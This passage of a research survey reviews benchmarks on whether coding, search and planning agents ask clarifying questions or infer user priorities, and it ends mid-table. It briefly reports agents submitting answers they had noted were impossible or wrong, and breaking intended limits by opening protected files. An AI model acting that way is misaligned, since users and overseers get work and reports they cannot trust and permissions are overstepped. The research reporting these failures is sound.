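Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split the work between two agents so that looking for missing information doesn't compete with coding. An Intent Agent reads the history of the run and looks for missing information, while a Main Agent explores and edits the code. They tested the pair on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that check each fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

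*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article on the revised paper, reports that an agent unable to ask questions resolved 54.8%, while one given the full issue text resolved 70.4%. The pair closed nearly all of that gap. It asked mostly in the early and middle parts of the run, whereas the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had probably already committed to an approach.

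According to the same article, the pair asked questions on 68.8% of the issues. On the rest it resolved 76.9%, about as many as the agent that could not ask (77.6%), so not asking did little or no harm. Where it did ask, it resolved 66.0%, while the article's figures imply about 44% for the agent that could not ask, so the answers evidently helped. But Edwards and Schuster describe the pair as saving its questions for complex issues, and an agent that asks whenever a task is hard would show the same pattern. Every issue in the comparison was underspecified, so the result can't show whether the pair would also have asked about issues that were hard but clear.

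In Fang and colleagues' independent test, the method performed much worse. It asked 23.6% of the needed questions, compared with 19.3% for a model that just had the option of asking, and about a third of the questions it asked were needed. The test used shorter programming exercises and set a limit of five questions. An agent that watches a run probably has more information to work with when the run is long and there is a whole repository to explore.

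### Whether these methods would notice an open tradeoff

All of these tests removed facts or simple preferences, such as a colour. Matsnev kept the price limit in his shortened shopping requests, so his agents never had to notice a missing budget. We therefore have to reason from how the methods work to predict how they would handle priorities.

SAGE-Agent can detect an unstated priority only if some tool has a parameter for it. A flight search may have one for maximum price, but hardly any tool has one for thoroughness, because an agent becomes more thorough by making more calls, not by filling in a call differently. If the checkout agent times the payment page on the test site, then the cart, then the database, each call has a certainty of 1, so nothing in the calls would show that the owner wanted the agent to stop after the first.

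A developer could add parameters for the time limit and monthly cost of the whole job. But an unknown amount of money has unlimited possible values, so its certainty would be 0.0001. The agent would then treat the budget as almost completely uncertain, even when every sensible plan was free. Offering three spending levels would raise the certainty to 1/3, which is more reasonable but still doesn't depend on whether the levels would lead to different work.

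Matsnev's prompt is broad enough to cover priorities, since it has the model consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. But nearly every request leaves some priority open, so a model that took the scale literally would score almost all of them at 0.5 or more and ask every time. Knowing that something is missing is useful when it's a file name, but with priorities the agent has to find the few gaps that would change the work.

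An Intent Agent would find little evidence of an open priority in the history, because work under the wrong priority usually goes smoothly. Huang and colleagues tested agents that weren't told the user's constraints, and they finished as many tasks as fully informed ones. Asking more questions may not help much, since the agents in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* asked many questions and still missed most of the tradeoffs that mattered to users.

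### Comparing plans

A more promising signal is how much the agent's plans differ when it assumes different priorities. The nearest tested method is Fang and colleagues' CONTRA, which applies this idea to program behaviour. A model lists possible questions, writes two plausible answers to each, and drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, it writes three programs under each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most of the programs written under one answer agree on an output and most of those written under the other agree on a different one. Requiring a majority makes a single coding mistake less likely to look like an ambiguity.

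CONTRA asked 38.0% of the needed questions on average, and 45.4% of the questions it asked were needed. Both figures are well above those for *Ask or Assume?*. With GPT-5-mini, removing the comparison of programs lowered the share of the agent's questions that were needed from 36.2% to 28.0%, although the agent then asked slightly more of the needed questions.

CONTRA compares only the programs' outputs. If one answer leads to a program that costs ten times as much to run but returns the same results, CONTRA discards the question. To detect priorities, an agent would also have to compare price, duration and reversibility. The method below is a proposal based on reasoning, not testing.

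Before starting, the agent drafts a few plans that all satisfy the request, each under a different assumed priority, such as lowest cost, earliest finish or best result. For the checkout page, it might estimate:

| Plan | Time needed | New cost | Page loads in | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the slow query | 1 hour | None | 3 seconds | Restore the old query |
| Rent a larger server | 10 minutes | $30 a month | 2 seconds | Cancel, but lose the first month's rent |
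| Rework the payment step | 3 days | None | 1 second | Lost orders can't be recovered |

No plan is best in every column, so the choice depends on how the owner weighs speed, money and risk. If the query fix brought the page down to 1 second, the tradeoff would be small. The server would still be ready 50 minutes sooner, but few owners would pay $30 a month for that, so the agent could go ahead without asking. A large difference between plans shows that a tradeoff exists, but the agent still has to check whether the context settles it and whether an answer is worth the interruption.

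The agent should choose the assumed priorities deliberately instead of sampling the same prompt several times. Repeated samples may agree because they all follow the model's usual habits, even though the owner's priority is still open. They may also differ because some of the plans are bad, the problem Fang and colleagues found with ClarifyGPT.

The comparison depends on the agent's estimates. If the agent wrongly expects the payment work to take an hour, the table no longer shows that the owner would have to wait days for the fastest page. The comparison also leaves out any option the agent doesn't think of, and a small task may not justify the time it takes to draft plans.

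Some tradeoffs become visible only during the work, so the agent would need to check for them again at certain points. Before the first step that spends money or can't be undone, it can look for a cheaper or safer way to continue. It is harder to notice when the work is becoming too thorough, because each extra measurement is a small step. The agent could set a checkpoint based on how long its shortest plan should take. If the query fix should take an hour and the agent is still investigating after two, it is using the owner's time for a more thorough job than the request clearly called for.

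## What clarifying-question benchmarks have found

Methods such as SAGE-Agent and CONTRA help an agent notice what a request leaves out, but most agents run without them. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks that measure how often ordinary agents ask for missing information and how much the answers help. Five of these benchmarks remove information, nearly always a fact, from tasks that agents can otherwise solve. Only AM-Bench, from Huang and colleagues, systematically removes limits on what an agent may do, and none of the five focuses on limits on money or time.

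### How the benchmarks work

Suppose a researcher wants to turn the checkout request into a test. She starts with a version that agents usually complete, which names the repository and says that the page must load within two seconds. She deletes the two-second target and checks that agents now tend to fail. She then gives the deleted line to a simulated user, which plays the shop owner and answers the agent's questions. She runs the agent under three conditions: with the full request, with the shortened request and nobody to ask, and with the shortened request and the simulated owner. She compares the success rates to see how much the missing line matters and how much of the loss the agent recovers by asking.

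Researchers differ most in how they remove information. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarize 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with instructions to leave out enough that a coding agent could not solve them. The summaries omit error messages and code snippets, which people often include even in incomplete bug reports, so the gaps are larger than most real ones.

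Pu and colleagues classify missing information more finely, by how it affects agents' results. Their LHAW pipeline splits a task into goals, constraints, inputs and context, then rates how much an agent needs each piece and how easily the agent could recover it if it were missing. The pipeline deletes a piece or makes its wording vaguer, and agents attempt the changed task several times. The gap is "outcome-critical" if they keep failing, "divergent" if their results vary, and "benign" if they succeed anyway. The published set has 285 variants of tasks in tool use, office work at a simulated company, and software repair. The benign variants can help identify over-asking, since a question about a benign gap is probably unnecessary. However, the labels depend on which agents attempted the tasks. A stronger agent might work out a missing detail, which would make an outcome-critical gap benign.

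In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), human annotators hid three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks. Half the tasks are software issues, and half are questions the agent answers by writing a database query. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous wording and 22% are contradictions. A task entered the benchmark only if agents with nobody to ask passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model came close to 90% when given the information needed to resolve every gap.

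Most of these gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 11% of the gaps when it had only the text of the database tasks, and 63% when it could also inspect the database. Similarly, the checkout agent might learn that the shop has two payment providers only after it opens the code.

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) test web search agents on DiscoBench, a benchmark of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each require a chain of searches. The researchers altered one to three steps in every chain, either by making a description vague enough to fit several people, works or versions, or by inserting a factual error. A simulated user has a clue for each of the 463 altered steps.

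In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues recorded whether each agent asked, then used the same agent's runs with full information to estimate what an answer would have achieved. There is no simulated user, so the results don't depend on how well a language model plays one. But the estimate assumes that the answer would supply everything missing, and it doesn't account for any rule the agent had already broken before it asked.

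The researchers also need to score the questions, since a benchmark that counts only successes would reward an agent for asking about everything. Elfeki and colleagues measure precision, the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that its questions resolve. They combine the two into a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

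An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Unlike the value-of-information calculation, the score weights every gap equally, so a question about date format counts as much as one that prevents lost orders.

### How often agents ask

Without an instruction to ask questions, the models that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested almost never did. The researchers therefore added one, gave each model either the full issue or the summary, and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. A mild version of the instruction told the model to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong version said that the model's success depended on having every detail.

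| Model | Details missing but no question: mild | Details missing but no question: strong | Nothing missing but asked: mild | Nothing missing but asked: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

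The strong wording affected the models very differently. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about most of the incomplete issues but also about more than a third of the complete ones. Deepseek-v2 asked less often than before, Llama 3.1 asked nearly every time, even when nothing was missing, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved both at asking about incomplete issues and at not asking about complete ones. A developer who writes "ask if you are unsure" into an agent's instructions therefore has to test the effect with each new model.

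In this test, a question asked on the tenth turn would count as not asking. This matters less than it would in HiL-Bench, because the summaries visibly lack detail from the start.

Huang and colleagues found that the type of gap makes a large difference. In AM-Bench, each piece of information was either vague or missing altogether, and agents asked in the following shares of runs:

| What was unclear | Vague | Missing |
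|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints (such as permissions) | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Agents asked much more often when the goal was missing than when it was vague, probably because they could still act on a vague goal. Whether a constraint was vague or missing made almost no difference to how often they asked.

How often a model asks also depends on the harness. On the same tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% in one called OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol instead asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). We should therefore be careful with claims such as "this model rarely asks" when they rest on a single harness.

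The search agents also asked too little. Questions had 2.2 blurred steps on average. When Tao and colleagues gave the models no hint that a question might be ambiguous, even the model that asked most, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, asked only 0.84 times per question, and Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 times. A reminder to look out for ambiguity raised Doubao's figure to 1.40 and Qwen's to 0.42. These counts somewhat understate the agents' willingness to ask, because some agents went wrong before they reached the later steps.

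### How far answers restore performance

To measure the benefit of answers separately, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues from the summaries as from the full text. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. All six models solved significantly more issues than they did from the summaries alone, but still fewer than they did from the full text.

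Elfeki and colleagues let the agent decide whether to ask, and the results were far worse. Success in the next table means passing the task in at least one of three attempts.

| Task and model | Success with full information | Success with the option to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Database: GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
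| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| Software: GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

Across both kinds of task, the models passed between 75% and 89% of tasks with full information and between 4% and 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The drop is partly a result of the design, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass and a database task has about four. If Claude Opus 4.6 found each gap independently with a probability of 62%, it would find all four in about 15% of attempts. It would find all four at least once in three attempts 38% of the time, which is also its actual pass rate. The match may be a coincidence, but the arithmetic shows that an agent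 can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks.

In real work, a result with some mistakes is often still useful. A store owner can use a checkout page that loads quickly even if it logs errors in the wrong format. HiL-Bench's figures are therefore better evidence of how many gaps agents overlook than of how often they would deliver something worthless.

Guessing looks less harmful in DiscoBench. Across nine models, agents that searched and then asked got through 93.4% of the blurred steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after little or no searching and 51.9% for those that kept searching before they guessed. At a 56.5% success rate, three guesses in a row would all be right only about 18% of the time, assuming the guesses are independent.

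Tao and colleagues interpret the result for heavy searching as a failure to act on doubt, in which the agent has found several candidates but looks for more evidence instead of asking. For eight of the nine models, guessing early did better than searching heavily. But the agents chose when to search and when to ask, so they may have searched longest on the hardest steps. The gap between asking and guessing is too large for difficulty alone to explain, especially since the user's clue was written to resolve the ambiguity.

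Clarifying answers restored part of the accuracy that models lost to ambiguity on whole questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81.0% of the questions correctly when the researchers removed the ambiguity, 40.8% when they left it in, and 53.1% when they left it in but reminded the model to look out for it. Pu and colleagues also report that asking recovered a substantial part of the lost success on all three of their task sources. They found that recovery was usually incomplete because an early misunderstanding leads to further mistakes, although GPT-5.2 recovered fully on software repair.

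Huang and colleagues estimate the value of answers separately from agents' willingness to ask. When constraints were missing, agents asked in so few runs that their questions covered only 4.2% of the failures that full information would have prevented. For missing goals, the figure was 37.0%. But in the cases where agents did ask about something when constraints were missing, the same agents succeeded 64.8% of the time with full information. Asking more often would probably have helped the agents a good deal.

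### Which models ask too much

Benchmark results differ on which models over-ask. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. It made large gains, but each question contributed less. In HiL-Bench, the two GPT models asked the fewest questions, between 1.0 and 1.8 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four. The two studies used different model versions, harnesses and instructions. AM-Bench shows that changing the harness alone can reverse which of two models asks more, so neither result is strong evidence about a model family in general.

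The quality of a model's questions can also vary with the type of task. On database tasks, 62% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions targeted a real gap, but on software issues only 28% did. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, more than any other model, and just under half of them were on target. On software issues, the GPT models asked the most accurate questions but left about 70% of the gaps unresolved.

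Asking more questions does not guarantee that an agent gains more information. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they gained almost the same amount of information, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of what information each model had. The researchers attribute this to Claude's habit of exploring the code first and asking only about what it cannot find there. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen, because its tendency to ask was so weak that the researchers required it to ask questions before starting on the problem.

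Agents also don't always use the good answers they get. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched the code for a faulty file after the user had told it where the file was. In DiscoBench, Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as often after the reminder, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Across the ten models with results in both conditions, average accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%, a modest gain given that the agents became much better at detecting ambiguity.

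Agents sometimes fail even after recognizing the problem. Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify what went wrong in each failed run. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a task was impossible as stated but submitted an answer anyway, even though it could have asked. This pattern rests on few cases. In eight of 20 runs where the agent pursued the wrong objective or made something up, it submitted work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong.

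### Whether newer models do better

The clearest progress is between two Claude models. With the mild instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask questions on 81% of incomplete issues, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, on 44%. Qwen 3 Coder solves software issues about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 but never asked questions on the incomplete ones, so skill at the task evidently does not make a model likely to ask.

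AM-Bench gives more recent evidence for this. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when they had full information. When information was vague or missing, they had the lowest, at 17.0% and 13.6%, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The GPT models asked less often than the other three, so waiting for answers does not explain their lower success rates.

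Together, the benchmarks can't show a trend over time because each uses different tasks and defines success differently. They also lag behind the newest systems. GPT-6 Astra did well in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, where the prompts displayed the gap, but none of the five papers tests whether it would notice a gap halfway through a long task.

### What the results say about priorities

Almost everything that Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench and DiscoBench withhold from the agent is a fact. Elfeki and colleagues require this, since every gap must have one exact answer that the agent could not guess. They rejected common defaults, such as three retries after an error, because an experienced developer would get them right without asking. A budget of $50 a month is an exact answer, but it would still be hard to include because code that costs $80 a month to run passes the same tests as code that costs $50, so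 the missing budget would not make the agent fail.

A few of the benchmark's contradictions come close to tradeoffs. In one, part of the specification favours keeping referral information in web links, while another part favours removing it. A real shop owner might have to weigh marketing data against customers' privacy, but the simulated human in the benchmark already has a decision and gives it to the agent.

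DiscoBench has a related category: in 53 of its 463 blurred steps, the answer depends on an unstated standard, such as which ranking the user has in mind. Agents found these harder to detect than factual errors, because any of the standards leads to a plausible answer and nothing in the search results contradicts it. An unstated priority would be hard to notice for the same reason. But each of these steps has one correct answer, and Tao and colleagues explicitly leave subjective preferences for later work.

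LHAW removes constraints, among other details, from its tasks, but it excludes variants that become a different valid task. This rule leaves out many cases where the user's priorities are open. LHAW's overall scores also combine results for missing constraints with those for missing goals, inputs and context.

AM-Bench is the best source on limits to what an agent may do, but the way it removes those limits weakens the result. In one task, the agent must find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints replaces this rule with an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Its tool descriptions also no longer mention that the material is private, but opening it still counts as a violation. An agent that opens the material is following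 the request and has no obvious reason to ask first.

Huang and colleagues' instructions for writing the tasks allowed similar wording elsewhere, so agents rarely asked about missing constraints (4.9%) partly because the wording invited them to go ahead. The versions with vague constraints are a fairer test. In the vague version of the meeting task, the agent still learns that it must not retrieve secret material, though the tool descriptions make the protected files sound like part of the submission. Across all the vague versions, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs and broke the intended rules in more than half. These results still support the finding that agents seldom ask about limits, but they are less dramatic than the headline result, in which no run succeeded.

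Agents often fail to ask even for facts they need to finish a task. An unstated priority in a tradeoff gives them even less of a signal to ask, so they probably miss important priorities at least as often. Huang and colleagues' results for constraints also suggest this.

An agent can reasonably leave some questions about priorities unasked, though. The researchers chose most of the gaps in these benchmarks because agents fail without the answer, so in HiL-Bench an agent that never asks is nearly always wrong. But an agent that asked the shop owner about money, time, thoroughness and risk before every job might resolve every gap and still be unbearable to work with.

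A benchmark for priorities would therefore need a different design. It could have several simulated owners make the same checkout request, one in a hurry, one short of money and one afraid of breaking the live shop, and score each result by that owner's priorities. It would also need jobs where all the owners would choose the same plan, so that asking about priorities counts as over-asking. The flight task used by Dong and colleagues does include users who prefer different flights, but the agent only has to pick a flight and can't discover a new tradeoff partway through.

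### The limits of simulated users

A simulated user answers at once, never tires and has the correct answer ready, whereas a real user, such as a shop owner, may take three hours to reply, misunderstand the question or have forgotten which server the payment page runs on. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one, and Tao and colleagues say that theirs may lack the noise and unpredictability of real people.

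The simulated user in Ambig-SWE is also given the full issue, the developers' later discussion of it and the names of the files that need changing. Few people who report a bug could name those files, but most of the models solved more issues when they got this information. The 89% figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore probably higher than it would be with real users, though the model asked for file locations in only about one issue in eight.

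In other ways, simulated users are less helpful than people. In HiL-Bench, a language model compares each question with the task's hidden gaps and returns either a stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". It rejects broad questions and gives at most one answer at a time. An owner asked "How fast should the page be, and does that include phones?" would normally answer both parts, but the benchmark would answer only one. In a check against human judgements, the model also missed 9% of the valid questions. Some of the agents' apparent failures may therefore be reasonable questions that the simulated user did not answer.

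Pu and colleagues partly represented the burden of questions on the user by describing the user to the agent as anything from a readily available supervisor to a busy executive. Agents asked the busier users fewer questions, which shows that they can respond to a description of how busy someone is. But a language model playing an executive loses nothing when an agent interrupts it, so only studies of real people can measure the burden itself.

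For priorities, the most serious problem is that a simulated user's preferences are set in advance. If the researcher stores "at most $50 a month", an agent that asks for a budget gets a clear figure. A real user may not have a figure until they see what the money would buy. Such a benchmark would reward agents for asking about budgets in the abstract, even if real users could answer much better when choosing between two concrete plans.

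## Inferring priorities from context and past behaviour

An agent doesn't need to ask about a priority it can work out from the request, the workspace or the user's past choices. A contractor who has worked for the shop owner for a year wouldn't ask whether to test a change before putting it live. Much of the research on getting agents to infer priorities this way is about finding and storing evidence about the user, but many failures come from applying that evidence to situations it doesn't fit.

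### Evidence in the request, the workspace and the history

The wording of a request is the most direct evidence of the user's priorities. "Take a quick look at the checkout page" limits how much time the agent should spend. If the request is "Check my backup before I wipe the disk", the agent should compare every file, even if that takes an hour and the user hasn't mentioned thoroughness, because a file missing from the backup would be gone for good. Wording can mislead, since people write "quick question" out of politeness.

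The workspace also gives evidence of priorities, though less directly. A repository with many tests and a rule that two people review every change probably belongs to a team that accepts slower work in exchange for fewer faults. A mistake could reach customers if the agent has access to a production system, but would do little harm in a sandbox (a copy cut off from the live system). Agents may not use this evidence, however. Ji and colleagues found that coding agents went ahead about as often in shared or production systems as in contained ones.

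Past behaviour includes the options a user picked, the actions they approved or refused, and the changes they made to the agent's output. Many products also have a memory, often a set of short notes such as "prefers small changes", which the software adds to the model's context in later sessions. A model infers each note from earlier evidence, and if it inferred wrongly, every later session starts with the mistake.

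### From past choices to a probability

Suppose that an agent offered the shop owner a fast and a thorough option on each of five earlier tasks, and he picked the fast one four times. To keep things simple, suppose also that every user is either speed-minded or thorough. Bayes' rule gives the odds that this owner is speed-minded:

odds after the choices = odds before × P(choices | speed-minded) / P(choices | thorough)

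The two probabilities come from a choice model, which specifies how often each kind of user picks each option. If speed-minded users pick the fast option 80% of the time and thorough users 30%, then:

- P(choices | speed-minded) = 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819
- P(choices | thorough) = 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0057

The first is about 14.4 times the second, so an agent that started with even odds should now be about 94% sure that the owner is speed-minded.

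But if the five tasks were trivial, such as correcting typos, thorough users would pick the fast option 75% of the time, because there would be little to be thorough about. Their probability of making these choices becomes 0.75⁴ × 0.25 = 0.0791, almost the same as for speed-minded users. The history is then almost no evidence of the user's priorities, and the agent should be only about 51% sure that the user is speed-minded.

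The difference changes whether the agent should ask about the checkout page. With the utilities from the earlier example, a question adds 0.65 points at 94%, less than the 1-point penalty for interrupting, so the agent should do the quick pass without asking. At 51%, the deep pass is the better guess and a question adds about 3 points, so the agent should ask. An agent that counted the fast choices without considering the tasks would wrongly skip the question.

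A longer history of trivial tasks adds evidence slowly. One fast choice on a serious task multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, while one on a trivial task multiplies them by 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07. The owner would have to pick the fast option on about 15 trivial tasks in a row to provide as much evidence as one fast choice on a serious task.

The logit model, a common model of choice, explains why the percentages differ between tasks. In this model, the probability that a user picks the fast option is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how much better the user finds that option, relative to the randomness in their choices. The 80% for speed-minded users corresponds to d = 1.4, and the 30% for thorough users to d = −0.85. When the task is fixing a typo, even thorough users gain little from extra checking, so their d rises to about 1.1, which gives 75%.

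When the options differ in price and quality, the same model can estimate how heavily someone weighs each. The ratio of the two weights is a tradeoff preference, in dollars per unit of quality. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) used a logit model to recover the preferences of 28 language models from their choices in 3,600 hotel-booking tasks. On identical tasks, the average price of the rooms they booked ranged from $247 to $393 a night, depending on how the model traded price against quality. These are the models' own preferences rather than users', so the study demonstrates the method but not that an agent can apply it to a person. It also suggests that when an agent learns nothing about a user's priorities, the amount the user pays depends on which model makes the booking.

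### Learning from edits and corrections

An edit is also a choice, because the user replaces one version with another they prefer. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework in which an agent drafts a text, infers the user's preferences from their edits, and applies them to later drafts. Its learning method, CIPHER, outperformed the alternatives on two writing tasks in which GPT-4 simulated the user.

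*PREDICT* (2024) criticizes the preferences used in PRELUDE. Some, such as a preference for "clear" writing, hardly affected the text because they describe what language models produce anyway. Others recurred, with "short", "brief" or "concise" appearing in four of the five summarization contexts. An agent could therefore do fairly well without learning much about a particular context. The preferences also concern style, and PRELUDE does not test how much time or money a user would spend on a better result.

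*TellOnce* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. It turns a user's correction into a rule with a stated scope, such as the current project, and checks the agent's later actions against it. The paper also measures how well six models follow such preferences without the checks:

| What the agent received | Applicable preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
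| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |

Even when agents were given every rule, they violated nearly half of the preferences that applied, so better inference of what users want would solve only part of the problem.

### Inference from long conversations

Several benchmarks embed user preferences in long conversations with a chatbot. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes one of them, PrefEval, which has 1,000 preference-question pairs on 20 everyday topics, such as restaurants, fitness and work style. Users state some preferences outright and only imply others. Unrelated conversation separates each preference from the later question, so the model has to find the preference and apply it.

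*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which most user preferences are implicit. For example, a simulated user asks for help polishing an email that mentions what they like to eat, and the chatbot should take this into account when the user later asks about food. The benchmark has 1,000 simulated users, more than 20,000 preferences and 5,000 test questions. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers are reasonable but only one fits the user. The researchers discarded about 70% of the questions they generated, including those that a model could answer without the conversation history.

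Leading models were 37–48% accurate according to the paper's abstract, but its main text gives 40–55% for versions of GPT-5. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The models with stronger reasoning did best, and the researchers conclude that a longer context window is not enough. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write a memory of about 2,000 tokens and answer from it, and it reached 55% accuracy. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may do better.

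*Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often did well when asked about a preference but poorly when they had to act on it. The most common cause was misunderstanding the stored information rather than failing to retrieve it. So an agent that correctly recalls that a shop owner doesn't like changes on the live site may still make them.

The preferences in most of these tests are tastes, habits, or facts about the user's life. Inferring that a user loves spicy food doesn't show how much more they would pay for a better restaurant. PersonaMem-Evo, a successor included in *EvoArena* (2026), comes somewhat closer to testing priorities. Its simulated users reveal changing preferences through choices and constraints, and the model has to apply what it infers to a new kind of decision.

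### Tests on coding agents

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, paired a coding agent with a second agent that builds a model of the user from past sessions. They derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real sessions, covering coding habits and ways of communicating, and gave each profile a history of 20 sessions. They then turned 500 software issues into vague instructions and had a language model play a developer with one of the profiles. With Claude Sonnet 4, the pair resolved 59.7% of the issues, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary agent. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 57.4% and 13.5%.)

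The size of the gain is surprising, because the tests for whether an issue is resolved don't check whether the code suits the developer's habits. Part of the gain probably comes from better conversations. A simulated developer who dislikes long exchanges answers only one question and may refuse to answer if the agent asks too many at once. An agent that knows this from earlier sessions can get more of the missing facts. The gap was much smaller, 63.4% against 51.9%, on an earlier benchmark whose simulated user had no such profile.

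Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions in full or in part. One suggestion was to keep the code edit minimal, a preference about the scope of the work. But many developers would accept that advice even if the agent had learned nothing about them.

Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether the personal part matters. They collected 206 real sessions from 13 developers and used most of each developer's sessions to generate a "skill", a page of instructions for the agent. They then replayed the remaining sessions with a simulated developer, and a language model scored how well the agent completed each task. The main comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort:

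| Instructions | Average score out of 100 | Replays in which the simulated developer asked for more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 24.8% |
| This developer's preferences | 67.6 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's preferences | 67.8 | 27.6% |
| Guidance drawn from all developers | 68.4 | 30.0% |

Only the shared guidance was reliably better than no instructions, and another developer's preferences helped as much as the developer's own. The inferred preferences were mostly accurate but didn't improve the work. Two computer science students judged that about 87% of the claims they checked had at least weak support in the sessions. The scores measure task completion, so they may not reflect whether the code suits the developer's taste, but the simulated developers didn't ask for fewer changes either.

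Personal instructions did help when the developer had at least six past sessions related to the new task, raising the score by about 10 points over no instructions and by almost 6 over the shared guidance. This result is based on just 12 tasks, but it fits the Bayesian example, where a choice is informative only if the earlier task resembles the new one.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) comes closest to inferring a user's attitude to risk. It describes a coding agent that learns when to check in with a developer. The agent records approvals, refusals and corrections, and after every decision it updates a statistical model based on 13 properties of the proposed action, such as the size of the change and whether it affects security. Three refusals on one file make the agent check in more readily there, while five approvals on another file make it check in less readily.

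In a very small test, the researchers gave Hedwig a history from either a cautious or a permissive synthetic developer, then had it make 11 changes. They gave Claude Code the same preferences as written rules. With the cautious developer, Hedwig checked in six times and caught all four changes that a language model judged to need approval, while Claude Code caught two. With the permissive developer, no change needed approval, but Hedwig still checked in four times and Claude Code never did. Hedwig therefore checked in only two fewer times with the permissive developer, partly because its designers required some oversight even for trusted developers.

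None of these studies tests whether an agent can infer from past behaviour how a user weighs money, time, thoroughness and risk, and then carry out a new task to match. Dong and colleagues' flight task doesn't test this either, because it combines past choices with questions but ends when the agent picks a flight. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers web research as well as coding, but it rewards agents for following a user's stated preferences about how to interact, so it doesn't test inference from past behaviour.

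### Traits applied to the wrong task

The best evidence on speed, cost and risk is about agents misusing inferred priorities. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories that revealed a trait in the user's private life, then a professional task to which the trait didn't apply. In one of their 105 scenarios, the user skims novels and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The agent chose a comprehensive validation without the memories, but a quick one when it had them.

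For each tool call, the researchers counted the important settings that were worse than those the agent chose with no memories. They compared memories that revealed a trait with equally detailed memories that didn't. The table gives the results for two of the eight models.

| Trait in the memories | GPT-5.4: neutral memories | GPT-5.4: trait memories | Claude Sonnet 4.5: neutral memories | Claude Sonnet 4.5: trait memories |
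|---|---|---|---|---|
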